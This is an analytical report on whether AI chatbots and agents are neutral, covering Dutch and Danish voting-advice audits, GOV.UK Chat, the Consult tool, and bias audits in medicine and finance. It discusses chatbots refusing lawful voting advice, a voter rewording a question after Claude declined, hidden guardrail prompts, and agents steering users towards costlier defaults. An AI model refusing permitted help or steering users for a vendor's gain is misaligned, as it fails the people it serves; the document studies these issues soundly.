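Chatbots that match voters to parties also seem to favour some parties over others. Before the Dutch general election of 29 October 2025, the country's data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Le Chat, from the French company Mistral. For each party in parliament, it built 200 voter profiles that fit the party's positions, using statements from two established voting aids, StemWijzer and Kieskompas, as Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien (2025) report in *Fact check*. It then asked each chatbot for the three best parties for each profile.

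The chatbots put one of two parties first in over 56% of cases, and one chatbot did so in over 80%, according to Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *AP warns* (2025). The two parties were the far-right PVV, with 30%, and the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA, with 25% (Dutch News' *Chatbots make "unreliable" voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (2025)). Every party had the same number of profiles, so an accurate matcher would have put each party first about equally often. The previous election had brought 15 parties into parliament, so any two should together have come first in about 13% of cases. The chatbots almost never put the Christian Democrats (CDA) first, even when a profile exactly matched that party's views.

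Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Rapportage AI & Algoritmes Nederland* (2026) calls this a "vacuum cleaner effect" because each of the two parties sucks up the voters on its side. Joost van der Burgt, who managed the project, suggested that a language model settles on the party that seems a safe choice for that end of the spectrum. Fame can't fully explain the pattern, because the chatbots also recommended JA21, a young party with less media coverage, surprisingly often.

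A Danish team found a different set of favourites in February and March 2026. The researchers built fictitious voters from real candidates' answers to a published questionnaire and asked several models to recommend a party. According to *Researchers*, the University of Copenhagen's press release on the study, the models recommended the left-wing Red–Green Alliance, the centrist Moderates and the right-wing Liberal Alliance disproportionately often. Some models never put the Conservatives, Venstre or the Denmark Democrats first.

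So the pull towards the two ends that the Dutch authority found is not a general rule. The models in the Danish study also over-recommended a party well to the right, although their own answers to a candidate questionnaire put them at the centre or to the left of it, so they were not simply recommending parties close to their own apparent views. A vendor could remove the lean that a political quiz detects, and the chatbot could still give poor voting advice.

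Purpose-built voting aids use a published method. StemWijzer and Kieskompas ask about 30 questions and compare the answers with the parties' positions. Many aids, including Germany's Wahl-O-Mat, also let voters mark which issues matter more. A typical formula adds up the disagreements:

distance from a party = sum over all issues of (importance × |voter's position − party's position|).

Suppose a voter places themselves at 8 out of 11 on immigration, with importance 5, and at 3 on climate, with importance 2. Party A stands at 9 on both issues, so its distance is 5 × 1 + 2 × 6 = 17. Party B stands at 5 on immigration and 3 on climate, so its distance is 5 × 3 + 2 × 0 = 15, and B is the better match. If the voter lowers the importance of climate to 1, A's distance falls to 11 while B's stays at 15, so A becomes the better match, and anyone can see that the new weight changed the result.

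Such an aid is not neutral in every sense either. Its makers choose the statements, and leaving out farm animals puts an animal-rights party at a disadvantage. But journalists and parties can object to a missing statement because they can see the list. With a chatbot, nobody can tell which issues affected the recommendation. IO+'s *AI knows who you should vote for* describes an informal Dutch test in which ChatGPT recommended D66 because the party had recently been in government, a criterion that many voters would not have chosen.

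In *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, Atkinson and Saproza (2026) compared Gemini 3 Flash with this kind of formula. They gave the model the views of 6,022 German voters on taxes, immigration and climate, along with how important each issue was to each voter, and asked which party each voter should have supported in the 2025 election. They took the parties' positions from a survey of experts. Gemini's answer matched the formula's for 68% of voters.

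Following Gemini would also have moved just over half of voters from the party they had chosen to one closer to their views on the three issues. About 12% would have moved further away, and nothing would have changed for the rest. The gain was 43% larger for people with the least interest in politics than for those with the most. Voting aids mostly attract young, educated people who already follow politics, so a chatbot might reach the voters who need help more. But three issues are a small part of a voting decision, and few people will give a chatbot their opinions as numbers.

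Gemini's mistakes were also skewed towards the far right. It recommended the far-right AfD to 29% of the voters, compared with about 19% for the formula, and the far-left Die Linke to under 2%, compared with 5% for the formula. Most of the extra AfD recommendations went to people whom the formula had matched with another party on the right. A centre-right voter who trusted Gemini could therefore end up supporting a much more radical party, and neither the voter nor the researchers could find out why Gemini had recommended it.

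### The free-speech objection

In *Dutch Warning on Chatbots Echoes Trump Attacks on "Woke AI"*, the free-speech researchers Mchangama and Calvet-Bademunt (2025) criticise the Dutch authority's warning not to use chatbots for voting advice. They compare it to the Trump administration's campaign against "woke AI", since in both cases officials object to the political content that AI systems produce. They ask why a chatbot should meet a stricter standard than Europe's partisan newspapers, which urge readers to vote one way or another, and they doubt that anyone can measure neutrality neutrally.

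They worry more about legal powers. The EU's AI Act requires companies with powerful models to reduce "systemic risks", and they think a less liberal government could use this vague duty against lawful speech. They point to Turkey, where a court partly blocked Grok in July 2025 over replies the court considered insulting to President Erdoğan. They prefer a market with many models of different outlooks, including open-source ones, so that no authority or company controls what people hear.

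A regulator can reasonably reply that these chatbots differ from partisan newspapers, whose readers get the paper's opinion and usually know its politics. The profiles in the Dutch test contained the voter's own opinions, and the chatbot only had to find the party that shared them. A chatbot that recommends the PVV to someone with purely Christian Democratic views has made a mistake by that voter's own standards. A regulator can count such mistakes without deciding which party deserves votes. More competition would not necessarily help, because the authority found the problem in chatbots from four companies.

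The criticism is stronger against the authority's proposed remedies. A warning restricts nobody's speech, but the authority also asked companies to prevent people from using chatbots for voting advice. It wants AI systems that give such advice to meet the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, which the EU has since postponed until December 2027 at the earliest. Van der Burgt compared the refusal he wants to a chatbot's refusal to help make improvised weapons. That is a poor comparison, because voting advice is lawful and often useful.

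Refusals are also easy to get around. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a voter in Los Angeles who photographed her ballot and asked Claude whom to vote for. Claude declined at first, so she asked a more precise question. Atkinson and Saproza found that the models they tried usually gave a recommendation when pressed, and the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens concedes that companies' safeguards often fail. If refusals worked, they would deny help to the uninterested voters who seem to gain the most from it. In a Dutch survey reported by the University of Amsterdam (2025), 17.2% of people aged 18 to 34 said they were likely to ask AI for voting advice, compared with 5.9% of those aged 55 and over.

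A better remedy would combine the two kinds of tool, using a published formula to match voters with parties and show every party's score, and a chatbot to explain the statements. Researchers have already built parts of this. Wahl.Chat, launched before Germany's 2025 election, answers questions from party manifestos, attributes each claim to the party, and indicates when a manifesto has no answer. Naomi Kamoen of Tilburg University helped develop a Dutch chatbot that explains difficult terms in voting aids using answers written by researchers. A regulator could support such tools and keep publishing tests of the general chatbots, without telling any company which political opinions its model may express.

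### Acting for someone who has stated no preference

A voter can ignore bad advice, but an agent may act before the user checks its choice. Suppose someone tells an agent to book a train to Vienna on Friday without giving any other preferences. An agent set to buy the cheapest ticket books a slow train for €49, one set to save time books a fast train for €89, and one set to keep plans flexible books a refundable ticket on the fast train for €109. If 100,000 people give the same instruction, they pay €6 million more in total under the flexible setting than under the cheapest one. A vendor that earns a percentage of each sale therefore has a reason to prefer the flexible setting.

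The agent could ask the user, but answering ten questions might take as much effort as booking the ticket. The choice of questions can also steer the result. An agent that asks about legroom but never mentions price will probably sell more expensive seats, even if it follows every answer. For this reason, *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* treats questions as a possible route for commercial influence. The agent should probably ask when the options differ a lot in cost or when the user could not undo the choice. Otherwise, it could use the setting that most users would pick if asked, and tell the user which setting it used.

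Leaving things as they are is not a neutral default either. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) tested how models voted in 48 Swiss referendums. Grok voted yes in three and a Mistral model in eight, which the paper attributes to an aversion to change rather than ideology. A cautious "no" is still a vote for one side. An agent with the same habit, told to "sort out my phone contract", might let the contract renew, which suits the current provider. This is Raz's problem of the baseline again, since the agent favours someone whether it acts or not.

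Agents also run into defaults that other companies have set. If an airline cancels a flight, its claim form may offer a voucher or cash, with the voucher already ticked. An agent that files the form without changing the tick has let the airline choose for the passenger. The agent's vendor could have it treat pre-ticked boxes as unanswered whenever money is involved.

Bits of Freedom, a digital rights group, sued Meta because Facebook and Instagram made it hard to find the feed that was not based on profiling and kept switching users back after they chose it. In a preliminary ruling, a Dutch judge held that under the Digital Services Act users must be able to find the option easily and make it last. The ruling covers feeds, not purchases, but the principle suits agents well. Someone who has told an agent to buy the cheapest ticket should not have to repeat the instruction after every update.

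In a negotiation, the user wants an agent that takes their side, not a neutral one. A tenant wants an agent that argues for a lower rent, and the landlord wants one that argues for a higher one. If both use the same vendor's agent, each agent should act for its own user, and the vendor should be neutral between them by giving both the same quality of model by default and never revealing one side's limit to the other.

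Even then, the settings can determine who gains. Suppose the tenant would pay up to €1,000 a month and the landlord would accept €900. Two agents that make concessions at the same pace might settle at €950. If the landlord tells their agent to hold out and the tenant keeps the default, they might settle at €990, and the tenant would pay an extra €480 a year.

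## What does neutrality require of AI in public services?

Unlike a tenant's own agent, a housing official who answers the tenant's questions may not take the tenant's side. Officials had duties of neutrality long before governments used chatbots. These duties differ between legal systems, and a chatbot can meet one while breaking another.

### What officials owe the public

British civil servants work for the elected government and have to help it succeed. *The Civil Service code* requires them to serve the government "whatever its political persuasion" and forbids them to frustrate a policy by declining to act on it. They must also keep their own politics out of their advice, and behave so that a future government of another party could trust them. An official who thinks a benefit cut is cruel still has to explain it to claimants and carry it out, but must not ignore inconvenient facts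 when advising ministers on it.

German constitutional law also requires the government to be neutral towards political parties. In 2015 the far-right AfD planned a demonstration under the slogan "Red Card for Merkel", and the education minister, Johanna Wanka, wrote on her ministry's website that the AfD deserved the red card instead. The Federal Constitutional Court ruled that she had violated the party's right to compete on equal terms (*Violation of a party's right to equal opportunities in the political competition*, 2018). Under the ruling, a government may explain its policies and answer critics factually, but it has no "right to counter-attack".

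Whether a minister's remarks are lawful can depend on where they appear. When the interior minister, Horst Seehofer, criticised the AfD in an interview, the Federal Constitutional Court found the remarks lawful but not their publication on the ministry's website. It later ruled against Angela Merkel for remarks she made at an official press conference, and treated their publication on government websites as a separate violation (Federal Constitutional Court's *Statement by Federal Chancellor Merkel on the election of the Minister-President* (2022)). The underlying test is whether office-holders use means that their political competitors lack (Kulturpolitische Gesellschaft's collection of German case law (2026)), and a government chatbot is clearly such a means.

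Three of the eight judges voted against the Merkel ruling. One of them, Astrid Wallrabenstein, argued that citizens expect neutrality from administrators but not from governing politicians. Even on that view, public information about a specific subject has to be accurate, objective and restrained, so a chatbot that explains how to claim a benefit would have to meet this stricter standard.

Sweden's constitution focuses more on how authorities treat individuals. *The Instrument of Government* (2024) requires them to respect everyone's equality before the law and to be objective and impartial. Stockholm University's *Administrative law* tells staff that this means never letting personal opinions, friendships or family ties guide them. *The European Code of Good Administrative Behaviour*, the European Ombudsman's more detailed code for the staff of EU institutions, requires officials to treat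 people in the same situation alike, advise them on how to proceed, and reply in whichever of the EU's treaty languages they used.

The British, German and Swedish duties overlap, but they prohibit different failures. A chatbot that refused to explain a benefit cut because its model classifies the subject as controversial would fail to serve ministers, though it would not harm any party. If it explained the cut and called the opposition's alternative reckless, it would break the German rule. If it gave full answers in English and less complete ones in Polish, it would treat people unequally without favouring a party or obstructing ministers.

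### May GOV.UK Chat explain a policy's critics?

GOV.UK Chat is the British government's chatbot for questions about its services. It officially launched in the GOV.UK app on 14 May 2026, after a quiet release in March. In that early period more than 7,800 people asked it over 15,000 questions, most often about tax, driving and transport, and benefits, according to ICAEW's *Government's AI chatbot now available for tax queries*.

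The Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) explains how the chatbot handles messages. A model first decides what kind of message the user has sent, such as a greeting, a request for advice or a question that official guidance can answer. For a question, the software finds relevant passages on GOV.UK, and the model uses them to write an answer with links. If the guidance covers only part of the question, the user gets a partial answer. A further check can block the reply before the user sees it.

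GOV.UK Chat uses Anthropic's Claude, which the government has not trained further. DSIT's *GOV.UK Chat*, a transparency record from the pilot in October 2025, says the system instructs the model to ignore its training data. This instruction can usually stop the model from adding outside facts, but training still influences which words it uses and which point it puts first.

A chatbot that uses only official guidance suits British civil servants' duty to serve the government of the day. When a department updates a page, the chatbot's index updates too, so a new government's rules should replace the old ones quickly. A model that answered from its training data might go on describing the previous government's policy. The chatbot's answers, however, will rarely include critics' views. It can tell a claimant what has changed, but it can't draw on a charity's report about who has lost money.

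A benefits chatbot that explains the rules without debating them does roughly what people expect at a benefits office, although it is not balanced in the sense of giving each view equal space. Someone who asks how to claim needs the rules. If they ask for the arguments against the rules, the chatbot could reasonably say that this is outside its role and point them to the debates in Parliament.

However, neither the British code nor the German rulings forbid a fair account of critics' objections. The German court expressly allows a government to address objections objectively. Some objections also contain facts that claimants need. For example, a claimant deciding whether to appeal should be told if a court has ruled part of the policy unlawful, even if ministers would prefer not to publicise the ruling.

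Official text can also be slanted. In 2025 the Department for Work and Pensions titled its public consultation on changing disability benefits and employment support "Pathways to Work". Officials have to use the title to identify the policy, but it is also an argument for the policy. A chatbot that uses the title should therefore say plainly who would gain and who would lose.

Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK Chat Guardrails* explains that GOV.UK Chat's final check looks for "political rhetoric", among other things. The public cannot read the rule that defines it. According to Government Digital Service's *Open sourcing GOV.UK Chat*, the team published most of the code but kept the prompts private because tests showed they would help people trying to make the system misbehave. That is a good reason to hide the instructions that detect attacks, but a weaker one for hiding the political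 rule, since the team could publish a plain description with examples. People could then judge whether the check treats a minister's attack on the opposition the same way as the opposition's attack on a minister.

### Telling people what they could claim

Equal treatment is harder when people don't know what to ask for. Guardian's Allowance is a British benefit for people bringing up a child whose parents have died. One person might name the allowance and ask how to claim it. Another might write, "My sister and her husband have died and their son lives with me now. Is there any help?" Both people are in the same situation, so the assistant should tell both about the allowance. An assistant that answers only the literal question favours people who already understand the system.

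General-purpose models can get Guardian's Allowance wrong. The Open Data Institute, a British research organisation, compared models' answers to more than 22,000 computer-generated questions with the official answers on GOV.UK. One answer, from OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, restricted Guardian's Allowance to guardians of a child who had died, which would exclude everyone the benefit is meant for. Another, from Llama 3.1 8B, wrongly listed a court order as a requirement for adding an ex-partner's name to a child's birth certificate. Both are small models with downloadable weights, so the leading commercial systems may do better. But a local council that wants to run a model cheaply on its own computers might well choose one of that size.

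Wrongly telling someone that they can't claim a benefit usually does more harm than wrongly suggesting that they might. If the benefit is worth £1,000 and the form takes an hour that the applicant values at £20, applying is worthwhile whenever the chance of success is above 2%. An assistant should therefore be slow to rule people out, unless a mistaken claim could leave them with a debt or a penalty.

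A wrong answer that someone is ineligible is also difficult to challenge. The EU code requires officials to give reasons for a decision that harms someone and to say how to appeal. DSIT states in its record that GOV.UK Chat makes no decisions, and so lists no appeal process. That is formally correct, but a person who reads that they are ineligible may never apply, leaving no official decision to appeal.

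Whether to encourage more people to claim benefits is partly a political choice. A minister may decline to pay for an advertising campaign, and civil servants have to accept that. But as long as the law grants a benefit, an AI assistant should not steer people away from it to save money.

People should also get equally good answers whatever language or dialect they write in. This is worth checking because studies of general-purpose models have found that their political judgements shift with the language of the prompt. The Government Digital Service judged GOV.UK Chat on six criteria, including factual accuracy, completeness and reliability, but none of them involves comparing groups of users.

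An agency could make that comparison by putting the same questions to its chatbot in formal English, in dialect and in Polish, and counting the answers that leave out a condition or a deadline. If 90% of the English answers and 80% of the Polish answers were complete, Polish speakers would get an incomplete answer twice as often. An average across all users would barely show this difference if few of them wrote in Polish.

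### Summarising what the public said

The British government runs hundreds of public consultations a year, and some draw more than 100,000 responses. Its in-house AI team, the Incubator for AI, built a tool called Consult to sort the responses. Consult suggests themes for each question, such as "worries about losing income". The policy team edits the list of themes, and Consult then marks which ones each response contains.

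Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) tested the tool on the Pathways to Work consultation, where 125 people checked 87,738 responses to 17 questions. The evaluators measured agreement with a score called F1. For a single response,

F1 = 2 × (themes marked by both) ÷ (themes marked by one + themes marked by the other).

If a reviewer marks two themes and Consult marks only one of them, the F1 score is 2 × 1 ÷ (2 + 1), or 0.67. Perfect agreement scores 1.

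| Comparison | Responses | Identical themes | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two reviewers with each other | 17,000 | 65% | 0.710 |
| Consult with one reviewer | 70,738 | 73% | 0.816 |

The Incubator for AI concludes that Consult agrees with people more than people agree with one another, but the test favoured Consult. Reviewers started with Consult's themes already ticked and changed the ones they disagreed with. If two reviewers each add a different theme, each differs from Consult by one theme and from the other by two. Policy experts also gave feedback on the themes between the two phases, which may have improved them before the single reviewers began. A fairer test would have people sort the responses without seeing Consult's suggestions.

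Half of the checks took 19 seconds or less, but the reviewers still made corrections. They added 19,047 themes and removed 6,498, so by their judgement Consult missed a point much more often than it invented one. They also disagreed heavily with Consult on responses submitted through a campaign website. On those responses, Consult scored about 0.46 and 0.42 against human reviewers, who scored 0.48 against each other. Its score rose to 0.86 in a second round with one reviewer per response, and the evaluators do not explain why.

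The reviewers' corrections hardly changed which themes ranked highest. Themes moved by half a place on average, and none moved by more than three. This is reassuring about the most common opinions, but the comparison excluded any theme that appeared in fewer than 5% of the responses to a question, or fewer than 250 of 5,000 responses. Because a consultation is not a vote, a rare objection can be the most useful one. If ten deaf people point out that a new assessment takes place only by telephone, officials need to know, however low the point ranks.

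Another 4.5% of responses, or about 3,200, made a substantive point that no theme on the list covered. The evaluators take this low figure to mean that the list was complete enough. It also matters who approves the list, because the policy team can add, edit or remove themes, and that team works for the minister who proposed the change. The team could merge "this will push people into poverty" into "concerns about implementation" without altering any response. The same can happen when people do all the sorting, but with Consult a department could easily publish the tool's original list beside the approved one.

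The evaluation reports "no evidence of bias" but compared groups only by disability. Reviewers changed Consult's themes in 27.0% of responses from people who said they had a health condition or disability and in 27.6% of responses from those who said they had none. This result is useful for a consultation about disability benefits, though it too depends on reviewers who started from Consult's suggestions. It doesn't establish that Consult works equally well for people who write in broken English or dialect, or that it treats supporters and opponents of the policy alike, which is the most direct test of political neutrality.

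Results also vary between consultations. Incubator for AI's *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking* reports that Consult's F1 score was 0.76 on a Scottish consultation about cosmetic procedures, and that reviewers left its themes unchanged in 60% of responses. The team is testing Consult on a few live consultations and plans a wider release in 2027, so there is time for a blind comparison before then.

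### When a consumer product speaks for the state

Vendors choose default answers to suit consumers around the world, and those defaults can be wrong for an official. A consumer chatbot may reasonably avoid questions about elections, as Gemini did in 2024, but an election office has to tell people how to cast a vote. Officials also have to say what the law currently requires, whereas a consumer chatbot may present several views on whether a law is fair. Customers may like answers adapted to their past conversations, but a public authority has to be able to justify giving different answers to two people in the same situation.

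People also have more reason to rely on an official answer. ITPro's *UK government trials chatbots in bid to bolster small business support* reports that, during an early trial, GOV.UK Chat's developers said "users can trust the answer comes from government". The app warns users that answers may be inaccurate and encourages them to check the linked pages. But someone who turns to a chatbot because the pages are hard to follow will find it hard to check its answer against them.

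The influence is harder to see when officials use a general chatbot for their own work. AlgorithmWatch's *Could AI chatbots influence governments* gives the example of an official who uses one to summarise a complex policy. The chatbot's summary includes some objections and leaves out others, and the minister reads it as the official's advice. The British code, last updated in 2015, forbids officials to let their own political views determine that advice, but it does not mention views that come from a vendor's model.

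In guidance for German-speaking decision-makers, AlgorithmWatch (2026) recommends treating every chatbot answer as a draft full of choices that the reader did not make. Officials should also be able to show which of those choices they questioned and which they accepted. This takes time, and officials usually use chatbots to save time. This scrutiny matters most for advice to ministers and rules that affect many people. A biased caseworker affects one set of cases, and colleagues may notice that their own decisions differ. If every department summarises its evidence with the same model, the same objection could be missing from every summary, and nobody would have a different summary to compare them with.

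## What does neutrality require in medicine, law and finance?

Professional codes for doctors, lawyers and financial advisers require loyalty, independence, impartiality or respect for evidence but, unlike officials' codes, seldom require neutrality as such.

Loyalty means putting someone else's interests ahead of one's own. Lawyers and financial advisers owe it to their clients, and doctors to their patients. Independence means freedom from anyone who would profit from a particular answer. Auditors owe it to the investors who rely on a company's accounts, even though the company pays them. Impartiality means favouring neither side of a dispute, and judges and mediators owe it to both parties. An evidence standard requires advice to follow the best available research. Doctors owe such advice to their patients, and expert witnesses to the court.

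Someone can meet one of these standards and fail another. A barrister who argued the opponent's case as strongly as the client's would be impartial but would fail the client. A doctor who owns part of a scanning clinic isn't independent, but may still recommend the right scan. A hospital or law firm that asks a vendor for a "neutral" model therefore has to say which standard it means.

### Suitable advice and independent advice

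Under MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment services, advisers must find out what a client knows about investing, what losses the client could bear and what the money is for. They may then recommend only suitable products. The rule is not neutral between products, since a share fund may suit a 30-year-old saving for retirement but not someone who needs the money next year.

Several products can suit the same client, so a suitability rule still allows advisers to act in their own interest when choosing between them. Suppose two similar funds both suit a client with £50,000, and one charges 0.3% a year and the other 1.2%. The client pays £150 a year for the first and £600 for the second, which may also pay the adviser more. Best-interest duties are meant to deal with this. MiFID II requires firms to act in their clients' best interests, and a US rule, Regulation Best Interest, forbids brokers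 to put their own interests ahead of a retail customer's when they recommend an investment.

EU law lets advisers call themselves "independent" only if they assess a sufficiently wide range of products from different providers and keep no commissions from those providers, apart from minor benefits. Other advisers may accept commissions under certain conditions. The two requirements for independence don't concern the adviser's opinions. An independent adviser can believe that nearly everyone should own more shares, and the advice from an AI tool that surveys the whole market and takes no commission can reflect the same view.

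In Britain, a financial firm's duties depend on whether it gives advice or guidance. According to *The Mills Review*, a July 2026 report for the regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority, regulated advice involves a personal recommendation based on someone's circumstances, and only authorised firms may give it. Guidance gives people information or narrows their options without making a personal recommendation. Only about 9% of adults receive regulated advice in a year, partly because it is expensive.

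Since 6 April 2026 there has been a category between the two, called targeted support (Freeths' *Targeted support and the advice gap*). A firm with permission can make a suggestion designed for a group of people with similar characteristics. It must have reasonable grounds to think the suggestion will leave them better off than no support would (Investment International's *FCA confirms introduction of targeted support from spring 2026*).

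On 2 December 2026 the FCA also published final rules that make it easier to give personal advice on a single decision. Firms will need to review only the information relevant to that decision, not the client's whole finances (Wraight, 2026, *FCA finalises rules letting firms give narrower advice on single money decisions*). The advice must still be suitable. The rules take effect in June 2027.

### When should a doctor recommend something?

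Genetic counsellors come closest to neutrality in the everyday sense, because the ideal of non-directive counselling is to help people decide without steering them. If both parents carry a gene for cystic fibrosis, the counsellor explains that each child has a one-in-four chance of having the disease, what treatment can do, and which tests are available. The counsellor doesn't say whether to have children, because the answer depends on the parents' views about disability, abortion and family life. Wording can still influence the parents, since "a three-in-four chance of a child without the disease" means the same thing but sounds more hopeful. A chatbot should therefore probably give both figures.

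In most of medicine, patients expect a recommendation, and doctors may give one as long as they don't pressure the patient. British law sets out what doctors must tell the patient first. In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), an obstetrician had not told a woman with diabetes about a 9–10% risk that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during birth. The UK Supreme Court held that doctors must take reasonable care to make patients aware of material risks and of reasonable alternatives. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably think it significant, or if the doctor should know that this patient would.

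A standard list of risks is not enough. A slight risk of hand tremor may matter little to most patients but a great deal to a violinist. A chatbot that gives everyone the same text would be neutral between patients but would not meet the violinist's needs.

Clinical guidelines supply the evidence standard and separate strong recommendations from weaker ones. NICE, which writes guidelines for the health service in England, tells doctors to "offer" a treatment when the evidence of benefit is strong and to "consider" it when the balance is closer and the patient's preferences matter more. A chatbot that turned "consider" into "you should take" would make the patient's choice for them. This is a realistic worry, since the open-weight models that Tayebi Arasteh tested did no better than chance at stating evidence grades.

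### The advocate, the judge and the mediator

An advocate has to be partial, within limits. A tenant's lawyer presents the tenant's strongest case and leaves the landlord's to the landlord's lawyer, but may not mislead the court. A chatbot helping a tenant draft a defence against eviction should do the same. It would fail the tenant if it gave half the document to the landlord's arguments, but it should warn the tenant about those arguments privately.

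A judge must be impartial and appear impartial. English courts ask whether a fair-minded and informed observer would see a real possibility of bias. This test resembles the studies in which readers judge the slant of AI answers, but the courts' observer is imaginary, knows the relevant facts and belongs to no party. A mediator must also be impartial but cannot impose a decision, so a mediator's AI tool could describe both sides' interests without predicting who would win in court.

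Guidance for judges in England and Wales, updated in October 2025, allows them to use AI for tasks such as summarising long documents. It advises against using AI for legal analysis, or for research that the judge can't check, and it holds judges personally responsible for whatever appears in their name. It also warns that chatbots reflect biases in their training data and often rely heavily on American law. That slant could lead a judge to decide an English case wrongly, even though it has nothing to do with party politics.

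When advocates use AI, the courts have been more concerned about invented material than about bias. In June 2025 the High Court dealt with an £89 million claim in which the claimant's side cited 45 cases, 18 of which did not exist. It warned lawyers that they could face contempt proceedings if they put false material before a court without checking it.

The EU's AI Act also treats judges and advocates differently. Under the Act, AI that helps judges interpret facts and apply the law counts as high-risk, as do similar tools for settling disputes out of court. An advocate's drafting tool is not in that category. This seems sensible, since the opposing side can challenge a slanted brief, but perhaps nobody will notice a slant in the summary that the judge reads.

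### Do models treat patients alike?

In the US, doctors have long given patients from racial minorities less pain treatment than white patients, and models could have learned this pattern from medical text. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) tested this by changing only the patient's race and sex. Four open-weight models assessed six acute cases, such as a broken thigh bone, for every combination of four races and two sexes. Some descriptions stated the patient's identity, and others only suggested it through a name. A larger experiment gave the same six cases, plus 50 written by clinicians, to 17 models in 24 configurations.

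After correcting for the number of comparisons, the researchers found no difference between groups in either experiment, even across the 1,386 comparisons in the larger one. Every difference in pain ratings was equivalent to zero within a margin of one point on a ten-point scale. When they analysed each model separately, the few differences that remained favoured Black patients.

The evidence on opioids, the strongest painkillers, is less reassuring. The smaller experiment could have missed a gap of about 20 percentage points, which is larger than the gap in one study of a real emergency department, where 45% of women and 56% of men received an opioid for similar pain. The models also answered a single prompt in a fixed format, which is unlike most conversations with a patient or doctor.

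Responses varied far more between models than between patients. The same white male patient received the higher opioid dose in 6% to 93% of responses, depending on the model and its settings, although differences in software and prompt format may explain some of this range. A hospital that tested only for equal treatment could approve a model at either extreme. It would need a clinical guideline to judge which, if either, prescribes properly.

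Young and Matthews also review other audits that found bias, especially in emergency triage, where staff decide who needs care first. In their own earlier audit of five commercial models, changing the patient's gender changed between 9.9% and 43.8% of decisions. Models also change their answers when the same question is repeated, which happened in 2.5% to 23.7% of cases in a separate study of six models. The tasks differed, but this random variation could plausibly explain the 9.9% figure, though probably not the 43.8%. In another triage study, a history of mental illness, homelessness or drug use led models to make harmful changes to patients' priority, while race, language and insurance did not, so an audit limited to race and sex would miss the problem.

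LLMs may explain the same recommendation less clearly to some patients than to others. In *Dr. Bias*, Kondrup and Imouza (2025) asked LLMs medical questions while posing as patients of different sexes, ages and ethnicities. Indigenous and intersex patients received more complex, less readable advice. This matters for shared decisions because patients who can't follow an explanation can't weigh the risks.

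The bias sometimes works against more advantaged people. *Robust or Suggestible?* (2025) tested how well two models predicted harmful drug reactions for 25 kinds of user. GPT-4o was less accurate for highly educated and religious users. A small medical model did worse for people with postgraduate degrees or private insurance, and better for those with less education or unstable housing. Both models are now old, but the test is still useful because a user's religion should not affect how accurately a model predicts side effects.

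Users may also reveal who they are without stating it. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025) reports that models infer a user's identity from writing style alone and change their answers in medicine, legal information and advice on government benefits. When recommending whether to seek medical help, they applied different standards to patients of different ethnicities. So a model could pass a test that states the patient's race and still treat two patients differently because of how they write. The legal finding is especially worrying because tenants facing eviction have the same deadline whatever dialect they use.

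### Do models treat savers alike?

In finance, good advice should differ between people, so different advice does not by itself show bias. Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026), in *AI Financial Advice*, separated what people ask from how the model responds. They had 1,000 US adults write their own requests for advice on saving and investing, and gave GPT-5.2 the 952 that passed quality checks. They then had another LLM turn the advice into numbers, and simulated people who followed it throughout their lives.

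GPT-5.2's advice clearly favoured some assets, steering nearly everyone into diversified share funds and away from individual stocks, cryptocurrency and gold. It recommended a smaller proportion of shares as people aged past 45. These leanings broadly follow standard economic theory, and in the simulation nearly everyone who followed the advice had savings above $10,000 by the age of 30. The model's advice on spending was worse. It recommended sharp cuts after a job loss, even for people with enough savings, and too little spending in retirement.

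Men were advised to hold more in shares than women were. To find out why, the researchers took requests that didn't reveal the writer's gender and added labels such as "I am a man" at random. Differences in what men and women had written explained about two-thirds of the gap, and the label explained the other third. Labels for race had essentially no effect. Simulated people who used men's requests were about 5% richer at 60 than those who used women's, and there were gaps of similar size by financial literacy and by previous use of AI for financial guidance.

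Recommending fewer shares to women because of the label alone is hard to defend, since women live longer on average, which if anything is a reason to hold more. The effect of their requests is harder to judge. Some women may have asked for safer investments because they wanted them, and a loyal adviser should respect that. Others may have sounded cautious because they were unsure how to describe their finances. A licensed adviser has to ask questions that would help tell these cases apart, while a chatbot may just answer what the user typed.

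Wording changed the advice in other ways too. GPT-5.2 recommended more saving and fewer shares when people mentioned an uncertain economy, which is reasonable. It relied less on rules of thumb when a request detailed the person's finances and asked for advice in their best interest. People who know what to ask therefore get better advice, though they probably need it least. The main results were similar for Gemini 3 Flash and the newer GPT-5.6 Terra, so they are unlikely to be specific to one model.

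*The Indian Financial Automated Advice Bias (IFAAB) Dataset* (2026) keeps each request fixed while varying the user's gender, caste, education, job, age and district. These details substantially changed both the projected figures and the way the advice was framed. Some of that may be justified, because a civil servant's income is safer than a street trader's, but caste gives an adviser no such reason to change the advice.

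### One pension question, three systems

Suppose a 58-year-old in Britain has an £80,000 pension and a £20,000 mortgage at 5% interest, and asks, "Should I take my tax-free lump sum and pay off the mortgage?" People of that age can usually take a quarter of their pension tax-free, here £20,000. Paying off the mortgage would save about £1,000 in interest in the first year. The same money would earn £800 in the pension if investments grew by 4%, or £1,400 if they grew by 7%, before tax and charges. The right answer depends on how much risk the saver can bear, and on details such as a mortgage repayment fee or a valuable guarantee in the pension.

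The saver could ask a general chatbot, the assistant of a bank that has permission to provide targeted support, or an independent adviser who uses an AI tool.

| | General chatbot | Bank's assistant | Independent adviser's tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it may suggest | Anything, on the FCA's current view of such chatbots | A suggestion designed for similar savers | A personal recommendation |
| Test under financial rules | None | Reasonable grounds to expect a better position than without support | Suitable for this saver |
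| Must the firm look beyond its own products? | No | No | Yes |
| Can the saver complain to the Financial Ombudsman? | No | Yes | Yes |

A good chatbot would ask about the guarantee and the repayment fee, but no financial rule requires it to. It may also give more personal advice than the bank can. According to the FCA's review, regulated firms complain that they can't do the same, while unregulated AI systems may have as much influence without the same obligations.

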